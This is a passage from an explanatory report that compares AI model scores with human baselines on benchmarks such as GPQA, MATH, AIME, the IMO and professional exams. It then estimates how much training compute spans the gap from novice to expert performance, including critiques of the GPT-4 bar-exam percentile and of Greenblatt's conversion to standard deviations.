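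Flaws in the test may explain some of the remaining errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset for studying how well people and models spot faulty reasoning, had 20 experts, 17 of them with a doctorate in a relevant field, recheck the Diamond questions. It marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the question writers. A model that answered the other 191 correctly and missed those seven would score 96.5%, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. The true ceiling could be a little lower, since the experts worked from solutions based on the writers' explanations, which may have made them more likely to agree. It could also be higher for a model that has seen the answer key, because answers that match the key are marked correct even where the key is wrong.

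How long models took to cross the human range also depends on which expert score is used. They took fourteen months to go from 34% to 65%, but at least a year and a half to go from 34% to 81.2%. No model in Epoch AI's comparison of reported and independent scores passed 81.2% before 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all did.

The 2026 scores add little to the estimate of the width. The top ten entries on Vals AI's list lie within 2.3 points of each other, or about five questions, so a curve fitted to them would be almost flat whatever their training compute. Only the part of the curve below 82% matters for the novice and expert scores, and the models without reasoning training that scored in that range date from 2023 to early 2025.

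## Competition mathematics: the MATH dataset, AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad

Guessing helps little in competition mathematics, unlike in MMLU and GPQA, because each answer is a number, a formula or a proof. Competition organisers also test hundreds or thousands of people on the same paper under the same rules. However, the MATH dataset has a compute curve but only six human scores, while AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad have large human samples but almost no models with published compute.

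### Six students and 20 problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often Level 1, while problems from the AIME, a much harder invitational exam, are Level 5. A program compares the model's final answer with the official one and ignores the working.

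"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reports a human comparison in which university students had one hour to solve 20 problems drawn at random from the test set, doing all calculations by hand.

| Participant | Correct out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 | 40% |
| Ambivalent towards mathematics | 13 | 65% |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70% |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75% |
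| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several appearances at the US national olympiad | 18 | 90% |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% |

Even the lowest scorer was a doctoral student, so this "novice" had far more training than a crowd worker. The other five participants averaged 78%. If the student who was ambivalent about mathematics had served as the novice, the gap between the novice and expert marks would have been 25 points instead of 50.

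The upper mark of 90% reflects speed and care at least as much as knowledge, since contestants had three minutes per problem. The medallist lost both points to arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought an expert could in theory score 100% given enough time. The trial also could not distinguish a three-time gold medallist from a strong national contestant.

### Why the width of 2.9 OOMs is unsound

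Epoch AI's slope for MATH, 17 points per OOM of training compute, is based only on Level 5 problems. Dividing the 50-point gap between the human scores by this slope gives a width of 2.9 OOMs, or a compute ratio of about 870. However, the slope and the gap come from different sets of problems, since the students answered problems from all five levels.

The biggest GPT-2 model scored about 15% on Level 1 problems and about 4% on Level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report the students' scores by level, and a random sample of 20 problems would include only a few from Level 5. AIME results suggest how hard such problems are for people. Half of the students who qualify for the AIME solve no more than about a third of its problems, with an average of 12 minutes for each. Someone who dislikes mathematics would probably do much worse on such problems in three minutes, while the medallist's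 score would fall less. If, for illustration, their Level 5 scores were 10% and 85%, the width would be 4.4 OOMs, and the ratio would be about 30 times larger than the one from the mismatched pair.

The novice crossing point has the same problem, and the wide scatter of models around the MATH trend makes it less certain still.

### The forecast of 10^35 parameters

In 2021, models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% when shown eight solved examples. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to score 40% if the trend with model size continued.

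*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* estimates that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH, and its GPT-2 results reproduce that figure. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of 1.5 points for 15 times the size, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^47 FLOP, about 10^21 times the largest known training run.

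In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored above 40% on the hardest problems alone, with fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would need better methods. They found that GPT-2 did worse when it wrote out a solution before answering (5.3% instead of 6.9%), but later models gained a great deal from working step by step. Their experiments also showed how much the training text mattered. After training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, the smallest GPT-2 matched a version of GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters.

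Better methods are only part of the explanation, because scaling also helped more than the forecast assumed. Within the Llama and Gemma families, a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 13 points on Level 5. The 2021 models were all at the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat, so a line through that part predicts the rest very poorly. The line was also imprecise, because on 5,000 questions the difference between the two GPT-2 scores has a standard error of about half a point. A gain of 2.5 points instead of 1.5 would have lowered the forecast from 10^35 parameters to about 10^25.

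### AIME: from a score to a rank

Students have three hours to answer the 15 questions on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so blind guessing scores almost zero. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, so scores run from 0 to 15.

Students qualify for the AIME through the AMC 10 or AMC 12, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for schools. *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released*, from the tutoring company Random Math, gives cut-offs between 96 and 105 points out of 150 for the four versions of those exams. The company unofficially estimates that roughly 3,000 students qualify each year. According to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, the best of them go on to the national olympiads from which the United States picks its international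 team.

Even in this selected group, scores are low. Sizzltek's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, lists these results:

| Paper | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 I | 5.89 | 5 |
| 2024 II | 5.45 | 5 |
| 2019 I | 5.88 | 6 |
| 2019 II | 6.47 | 6 |

A model that scores 5 therefore matches the typical qualifier. For any other score, counting the students who scored higher gives the model's rank. For example, if 3,000 students sit the paper, 150 of them score 12 or more, and 60 score 13 or more, a model with 12 points would share places 61 to 150, which puts it in the top 5% but not the top 2%. One extra correct answer moves a model past many students in the crowded middle of the distribution but few at the top.

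The rank also refers only to people who had already passed a difficult exam. The AIME has no novice score like the one crowd workers provide for MMLU, because most adults would score close to zero. A curve fitted to AIME scores could show where the typical qualifier and the national elite fall, but both groups are specialists by the standards of the other benchmarks.

OpenAI used this comparison when it announced o1 in September 2024. It reported average results on the two 2024 AIME exams for GPT-4o and for o1 with different numbers of attempts.

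| Model and method | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 |
| o1, one attempt per question | 11.1 |
| o1, agreement among 64 attempts | 12.5 |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as chosen by a scoring model | 13.9 |

OpenAI wrote that a score of 13.9 would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country and above the cut-off for the national olympiad. The top 500 are roughly the best sixth of about 3,000 qualifiers. But students submit only one answer to each question, so o1's single-answer score of 11.1 is the fairer one to rank against theirs. That score is still more than twice the median, though it is based on only 30 questions and has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

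OpenAI's models went from well below the typical qualifier to far above it within a few months in 2024. The crossing can be dated but not matched to a compute figure, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The last three rows describe the same trained model, so 2.8 points of the rise required no additional training compute.

The MAA writes new AIME questions every year. The two 2026 exams took place on 5 and 11 February, according to the MAA's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*. A model trained before those dates cannot have memorised the answers. Older exams are widely available online, so testing a model on them requires checking whether the questions were in its training data.

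### The moving medal line at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship for school students under 20. Contestants write full proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. The IMO's *Results* page lists the number of contestants, the medals and the cut-offs for every contest since 1959, so the IMO has the best-documented distribution of human scores of any test discussed so far.

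IMO medals depend on how contestants rank against each other. According to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), the jury orders contestants by total score and gives medals to at most half of them, unless two-thirds of its members vote for more. Gold, silver and bronze medals must be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold and the bronze cut-off is close to the median score.

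The medal cut-offs change with the difficulty of the exam. Contestants earned an average of 27.6% of the available points in 2021 and 48.4% in 2022, and the gold cut-off was ten points higher that year. The 2026 cut-offs come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Contestants | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Gold medallists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 619 | 12 | 19 | 24 | 52 (8.4%) |
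| 2022 | 589 | 23 | 29 | 34 | 44 (7.5%) |
| 2023 | 618 | 18 | 25 | 32 | 54 (8.7%) |
| 2024 | 609 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 58 (9.5%) |
| 2025 | 630 | 19 | 28 | 35 | 72 (11.4%) |
| 2026 | 666 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 55 (8.3%) |

Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored a combined 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. The same total would have won gold in 2021 but only bronze in 2022. Because the cutoff changes from year to year, anyone who marks "gold-medal level" on a compute curve has to name the year and, ideally, give the rank among contestants.

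### Gold in 2025, full marks in 2026

An experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medallists graded the OpenAI model's work, while Gemini Deep Think's result was officially certified. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) claims the same level for publicly available models whose proofs are repeatedly checked and revised.

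Myers's analysis shows that many contestants tied on 35 points. One of the rules he tested brings the number of golds as close as possible to a sixth of all medals, which was 53.5 in 2025. That rule would still have given 72 golds, so at most 35 contestants scored above 35 and at least 37 scored exactly 35. The two systems tied with this group, somewhere between the top 6% and the top 11% of the field. Only five contestants had full marks.

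The 2026 contest in Shanghai had 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), and seven contestants scored 42. The scores that developers and testers reported for AI systems are based on very different grading.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's official entry, which used three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) covers the perfect scores that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, announced for their systems, and a test of four other models by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) explains who graded each of these. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers tests of five models by the team behind AutoFyn, a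 program that runs AI agents on long tasks.

| System | Score | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports; Huawei announced the score |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu and press reports |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, in Das's test | 42 each | AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude |
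| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in the AutoFyn test | 42 | A different AI model, with three past IMO medallists reviewing its audits |

NVIDIA's score is the best documented of these, since Moshkov and colleagues published the submitted proofs and the points for each problem. The system received full credit on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. Huawei and Xiaohongshu say they met the same conditions as other entrants, and nothing in the reports contradicts them, but the companies announced their scores themselves. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu alone with the first perfect score.

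Das's results deserve the least weight, because AI graders make systematic mistakes on the proofs that matter. NVIDIA's internal checkers and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both gave the Nemotron proofs about 32 points, two more than the official graders. The whole excess came from problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI graders gave more credit to proofs that the official graders thought worth a single point. The AutoFyn test was graded more strictly, with 7 points for a complete argument and 0 for one with an essential step unproved. Human experts also looked over the audits.

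Problem 3 separated the strongest systems from the rest. In the AutoFyn test, all 18 runs of models below the frontier in the two agent programs failed to solve it. People also found it hard. Five of the six members of the British team scored 0 or 1 on it, and the sixth got full marks on the whole exam.

If the perfect scores stand, the best systems have matched the top 1% of contestants. The contest could then no longer rank them, because the maximum score is 42.

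### What the thresholds say about compute

NVIDIA's entry is one of the few gold-level results with enough published detail to estimate compute. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of Llama 3.1-405B's total.

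This is an upper bound on the pretraining compute needed for gold with 2026 methods, since a smaller model might also have won gold. It also excludes a good deal of other training. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teacher models and passed their skills on to Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moshkov and colleagues then trained one version on proofs written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another developer's model, and a second version by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for proofs that a judge accepts.

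The contest run generated 2.31 billion tokens in 4,800 hours of chip time. At two operations per active parameter and token, that is about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/26,000 of the compute used for pretraining. The same system kept running past the time limit and found a better proof for problem 6 after almost eight and a half hours. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave this proof 4 points instead of 1, which would have raised the total to 33.

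The software around a model can matter even more. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which moved it from the bronze range to the gold range with no change to the model. AutoFyn's makers ran this comparison and had an interest in a large gain, but 11 points is still most of the 13 points between the 2026 bronze and gold cut-offs. Expressing the gap between bronze and gold as a difference in training compute would require a slope in points per order of magnitude of compute, measured with the same software and grading throughout. Otherwise, a difference in software could be mistaken for a tenfold or hundredfold difference in training compute.

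The bound for the 2025 results is looser because neither OpenAI nor Google has published the compute of its gold-level system. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the largest known training run at the time, so gold at the 2025 contest took at most that much unless one of the two companies had done an undisclosed larger run. The 2025 bound is about 75 times the 2026 one, but this ratio does not measure a year's progress in efficiency, because both figures are upper limits and the true requirements could be far lower.

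The dates are more certain. AI systems reached the silver range at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and the gold range in July 2025, and companies reported full marks in July 2026. The 2024 result came from a different kind of system than the later ones. Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 relied on formal proof checking and took two to three days to produce four solutions. Because the contest is held once a year, a system could also have become good enough at any point in the preceding twelve months. The compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so this uncertainty alone amounts to 0.7 orders of magnitude.

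## Standardized and professional exams: turning percentiles into compute

MMLU and GPQA each have two human scores, while a public exam has a score for everyone who took it. A candidate's percentile is the share of test-takers who scored lower. Researchers can use the full distribution of scores to set a human baseline at the median candidate, the pass mark or the top 2% without recruiting anyone. The AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad also have such distributions, but only for students who had already qualified, whereas admissions and licensing exams cover a wider range of people.

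### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on more than 30 exams, contests and coding problem sets. GPT-4 could read images and GPT-3.5 could not, so OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on text alone. The table shows the percentiles for some of these exams. The LSAT is the American law school admission test, the SAT is used for college admission, and Advanced Placement (AP) exams test high school students on college-level material.

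| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th | about 90th | about 90th |
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 88th |
| SAT reading and writing | 87th | 93rd | 93rd |
| SAT mathematics | 70th | 89th | 89th |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 80th |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 99th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th | 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th | 43rd–59th |
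| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |

To get these figures, OpenAI ran the models on recent official exams or purchased practice exams. Contractors with grading experience marked the formal essays. OpenAI then combined the section scores into a total, using public approximations of each exam's scoring rules, and converted that total to a percentile using the latest published score distribution. The AP results are percentile ranges because those exams have only five grades. For example, a 5 in AP Biology, the top grade, covers everyone from the 85th percentile up.

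GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 varied by exam. It did no better on GRE writing and two AP English exams. On the AMC 10 mathematics contest, GPT-4 with image input scored 30 points, while GPT-3.5 scored 36.

On the multiple-choice sections, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% after pretraining and 74.0% after the further training that made it a chatbot. The multiple-choice scores therefore mostly reflect pretraining, which is what the compute figure covers, so these exams are useful for a compute curve.

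### The dispute over the bar exam

Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Multiple-choice questions make up half of its 400 points, and essays and practical writing tasks make up the rest. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind OpenAI's figure. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68% for the average human candidate, and scored about 297 in total (OpenAI lists 298). A score of 270 is enough to pass in most states that use the exam.

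GPT-4's reported 90th percentile on the bar exam is in serious doubt, though its pass is not. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish score distributions. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced the figure to a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. That chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

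Martínez recalculated GPT-4's standing against three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the distribution for those groups. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the mean) of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile. About 31% of first-timers score below 270. Removing them leaves GPT-4 ahead of 45% of those who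 passed, since (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.45. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its table lists that figure for a score of 300.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point answers the main objection, that February candidates are mostly people who have failed before. Martínez has the better argument about the comparison group, though his own percentiles rest on an assumed bell curve and on Illinois charts from before the state adopted the Uniform Bar Exam.

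The written half of GPT-4's score is also less reliable than the multiple-choice half. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 scored 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. But members of the original research team, with no reported training in bar exam grading, graded the essays. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland instead of using the official marking guides. If their scores were nine points too high, GPT-4's standing on the written parts would fall to the 24th percentile among first-timers and below the 5th among those who passed.

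The same score can be at the 90th percentile or the 45th, depending on the comparison group. In the New York State Bar Association's article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said the fairest comparison is with first-time test takers, or with people who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Despite the correction, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) puts frontier models' bar results "near the 90th percentile of human candidates".

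### Greenblatt's conversion to standard deviations

Percentiles are awkward to relate to compute because they are unevenly spaced. Moving from the 89th to the 99th percentile takes a much larger gain in score than moving from the 50th to the 60th. To account for this, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, converted each percentile to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average test-taker. On a bell curve, the 50th percentile is a z-score of 0, the 84th is 1 and the 98th is about 2.

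In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt subtracted GPT-3.5's z-score from that of text-only GPT-4 on several exams.

| Exam | GPT-3.5's z-score | GPT-4's z-score | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | −0.25 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| SAT (average of two parts) | 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 0.3 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
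| AP Calculus BC | about −1.8 | about 0 | 1.9 |

The AP Calculus z-scores here use the midpoints of the percentile ranges, which gives a gap of 1.8, close to Greenblatt's 1.9. The five gaps average 1.2.

He then estimated how much effective compute separates the two models. Outside estimates put GPT-3.5's training compute at about a tenth of GPT-4's, and OpenAI charged about 20 times less per token for GPT-3.5 when it came out. Greenblatt took this to suggest that GPT-3.5 was about ten times smaller and had trained on about as much text. A model that small, trained on that much text, uses compute less efficiently than a better-balanced one, so he estimated the gap in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. Dividing 1.2 by that range gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, which Greenblatt rounded to about one, "with big error bars".

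This rate turns any pair of percentiles into a compute width:

width = (z of the upper mark − z of the lower mark) / (standard deviations per OOM)

The 98th percentile is 2.05 standard deviations above the median candidate. At one standard deviation per OOM, closing that gap takes about 2 OOMs, or 100 times as much effective compute. If the rate is between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, the multiple is between about 50 and 370. The gap is smaller than the GPQA estimate of 3.0 to 3.3 OOMs, which is in physical compute and would be larger still in effective compute. The difference is plausible, since the median LSAT candidate has prepared for the LSAT, while GPQA's non-experts were working outside their field.

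### How well the estimate holds up

Greenblatt's rate comes from two models, so a mistake about either one's effective compute affects every exam in the same way. If the true gap between them were 2 OOMs, the rate would drop to 0.6 standard deviations per OOM, and the distance from the median to the 98th percentile would grow to 3.4 OOMs. The rate also varies by exam, from 0.3 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus, so the same distance could take anywhere from 1 to 6 OOMs.

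The average also depends on which exams are included and whether GPT-4 sees the images. Adding GRE writing, where GPT-4 did not improve on GPT-3.5, lowers it from 1.2 to 1.0. Using GPT-4's scores with images raises it to 1.5, because GPT-4 then reaches the 99th percentile on GRE verbal and the 80th on GRE quantitative. The text-only comparison is fairer, since GPT-3.5 also had to answer without the pictures, but it includes questions that neither model could fully read.

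Exams with a low ceiling understate the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was already at the 87th percentile in SAT reading and writing, which left GPT-4 little room to improve. Both models got the top grade on AP Environmental Science, so their grades don't distinguish them.

The larger problem is that a standard deviation represents a different amount of skill in each group of test-takers. Greenblatt's exams are mostly admissions tests with a broad range of candidates. On the bar exam, where nearly all candidates have been through law school, GPT-3.5 scored 213 points and GPT-4 scored 298. That 85-point gap is 2.4 of Martínez's standard deviations for first-timers, twice Greenblatt's average. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) found an even larger gap between the same two models on the in-service exam for American plastic surgery trainees. The score rose from 51% to 78%, and the percentile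 among 1,255 trainees rose from the 3rd to the 97th, or 3.8 standard deviations.

| Exams | Gap between the models | Standard deviations per OOM | Width from the 50th to the 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's five | 1.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 1.7–2.6 OOMs |
| Uniform Bar Exam, first-timers | 2.4 | 1.6–2.4 | 0.9–1.3 OOMs |
| Plastic surgery in-service exam | 3.8 | 2.5–3.8 | 0.5–0.8 OOMs |

People with similar training score close together. Among the plastic surgery trainees, one standard deviation is only about 7 percentage points, so a model that improves by 27 points passes nearly all of them. Professional exams also test widely published knowledge, which may help models more than people. The figure of one standard deviation per OOM describes the broad admissions tests and shouldn't be applied to specialists. Within a profession, going from the average member's score to the best members'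 scores may take much less than 2 OOMs.

The bar exam also allows a check that uses scores instead of z-scores. Katz and colleagues ran older models on the multiple-choice section. Curie and Babbage, two of OpenAI's smaller models, scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and a version of GPT-3 scored 34.2%. If that version is placed at GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 at Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, a straight line between them rises 23 points per OOM and crosses the average candidate's 68% at about 10^25 FLOP.

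Martínez's conversions suggest that a first-timer at the 98th percentile answers about 89% of the questions correctly. The 21 points between the two marks correspond to 0.9 OOMs of physical compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year between GPT-3's release in 2020 and GPT-4's in 2023, the width is about 1.6 effective OOMs, a little below Greenblatt's 2. But the upper mark is 13 points above GPT-4's score, and the curve probably flattens between the two, which would make the true width larger.

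The compute estimate from the same scores also depends on the comparison group. The median candidate scored about 264 points in February, and the median passing candidate scored about 301. If GPT-4's 85-point lead over GPT-3.5 took 1 to 1.5 OOMs of compute, that 37-point gap corresponds to 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs, or about 3 to 4.5 times as much compute. The wording of the prompt matters as much. On the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 scored at the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers with a bare prompt and at the 87th with worked examples and detailed instructions.

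### Greenblatt's other estimates

Greenblatt compared his exam result with scores on the AIME and Codeforces, a programming contest site, where OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about one standard deviation better than the model before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought a similar step from o1-preview to o1 plausible. These results match the exam figure but support it less than they appear to, because the tenfold steps are in reasoning training, while the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is mainly in pretraining.

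Two other comparisons give much higher rates. People whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps, which implies 6 standard deviations per OOM if compute grows in proportion to brain size, or 3 if a tenfold increase in compute makes a model only about three times larger. Greenblatt read AlphaGo Zero's playing strength off a published training curve. The program went from the level of roughly the 1,000th best human player to above the best in less than three times the training hours, or around 4 standard deviations per OOM. He noted that progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast, and that Go programs moved through the human range more slowly in practice.

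Greenblatt gave the most weight to the record of language models, but the other figures raised his best guess to about 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. He called the post more speculative than his usual work. He also doubted that standard deviations are the right unit near the top of a profession, where he thought they would predict faster progress than he expected. He proposed instead that each OOM improves a model's rank among professionals twentyfold, for instance from 2,000th to 100th. Both rates assume that developers use part of each OOM to run more and faster copies of the model, so a developer who used all of it to improve ability would gain more.

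### Percentiles since GPT-4

Few tests have published human distributions for comparison with newer models. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions on virology laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It ranks each model against individual expert virologists.

| Model | Score | Percentile among experts | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.4% | 61st | 0.3 |
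| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.9% | 69th | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75th | 0.7 |
| o1 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.2 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.6 |

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests and also found that o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on this test's text-only questions. Percentiles rise unevenly with scores. Between the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the score rose by less than 2 points but the percentile rose by 14. This may be partly because the experts did not all answer the same questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the human reference score comes from subsets of questions matched to each expert.

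The Beam report gives only the experts' average, 21.1% on the text-only questions. That average places one mark on a compute curve, but without the spread of scores we cannot calculate how many standard deviations a newer model is above the typical expert. We also cannot calculate a rate per OOM from the table, because the developers have not published training compute for these models, and much of the gain in o1 and o3 comes from reasoning training.

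Medical and legal exams offer larger or better-documented human groups. Spanish doctors compete for training posts through a national exam, and the highest-ranked choose first. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) converts the scores of open models into ranks. Google's Gemma-3-27B would have come about 1,628th on the 2023 scale, a rank at which 43 of the 45 specialties still had places. But the 95% interval from a single exam spans roughly 2,000 ranks, more than the distance between that rank and first place. The same score also ranks markedly higher on the 2024 scale, so yearly changes in the candidates or the exam's difficulty can shift the rank of an unchanged model.

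Models can still score well below strong candidates on essay exams. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) mixed essays by eight models with those of 42 Thai law students so that examiners graded them blind, which was not done at first for GPT-4's bar essays. The students averaged 12.04 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 4.65. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 96th percentile if scores are normally distributed. Five of the eight models scored at or below the median student. With only 42 students, the z-score of 1.7 has a standard error of about 0.24, not counting the uncertainty from using only three questions.

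Some comparisons use only the best human results. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compares models with the top scorers on Indian legal exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers' average on all four multiple-choice exams, by 25 marks on one of them. On written papers from the Advocate-on-Record exam, which lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court, all five graders gave it a lower total than the human candidate. Top scores alone cannot be converted to z-scores because they don't show how the other candidates' scores are spread out. There seems to be no comparable finance exam result with a full score distribution.

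On the LSAT, percentiles no longer distinguish the best models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the April 2025 exam, which was released after their training data cut-off. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, earning the maximum score of 180. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 missed one question each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed three. The median score among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 48 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the LSAT.

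## Correcting for prompting, tools, fine-tuning and reasoning training

A model's score depends on its training compute and on how people prepare and test it. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 16 points higher with fine-tuning than with a bare prompt. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how a better post-training recipe raised OLMoE, an open model, from 35 to 48 on its developers' average of evaluations, with most of the pretraining unchanged. Elicitation is everything developers and testers do after pretraining to draw out performance. It raises a model's point on the compute curve without moving it to the right, so the compute at which the curve crosses a human score depends on the elicitation used.

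### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one test may be much harder to win than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to rise to match the improvement from an elicitation method. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the method, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. On a straight compute curve this becomes

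compute-equivalent gain = 10^(points gained / slope)

One of their cases concerns a verifier, a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the verifier on human judgements of each reasoning step, instead of on final answers alone, raised the score by about 8 points. A larger model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 72%, compared with 52% for the smaller one. That is 20 points over 2.3 OOMs, or 8.7 points per OOM, so the 8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(8/8.7), or about 8.

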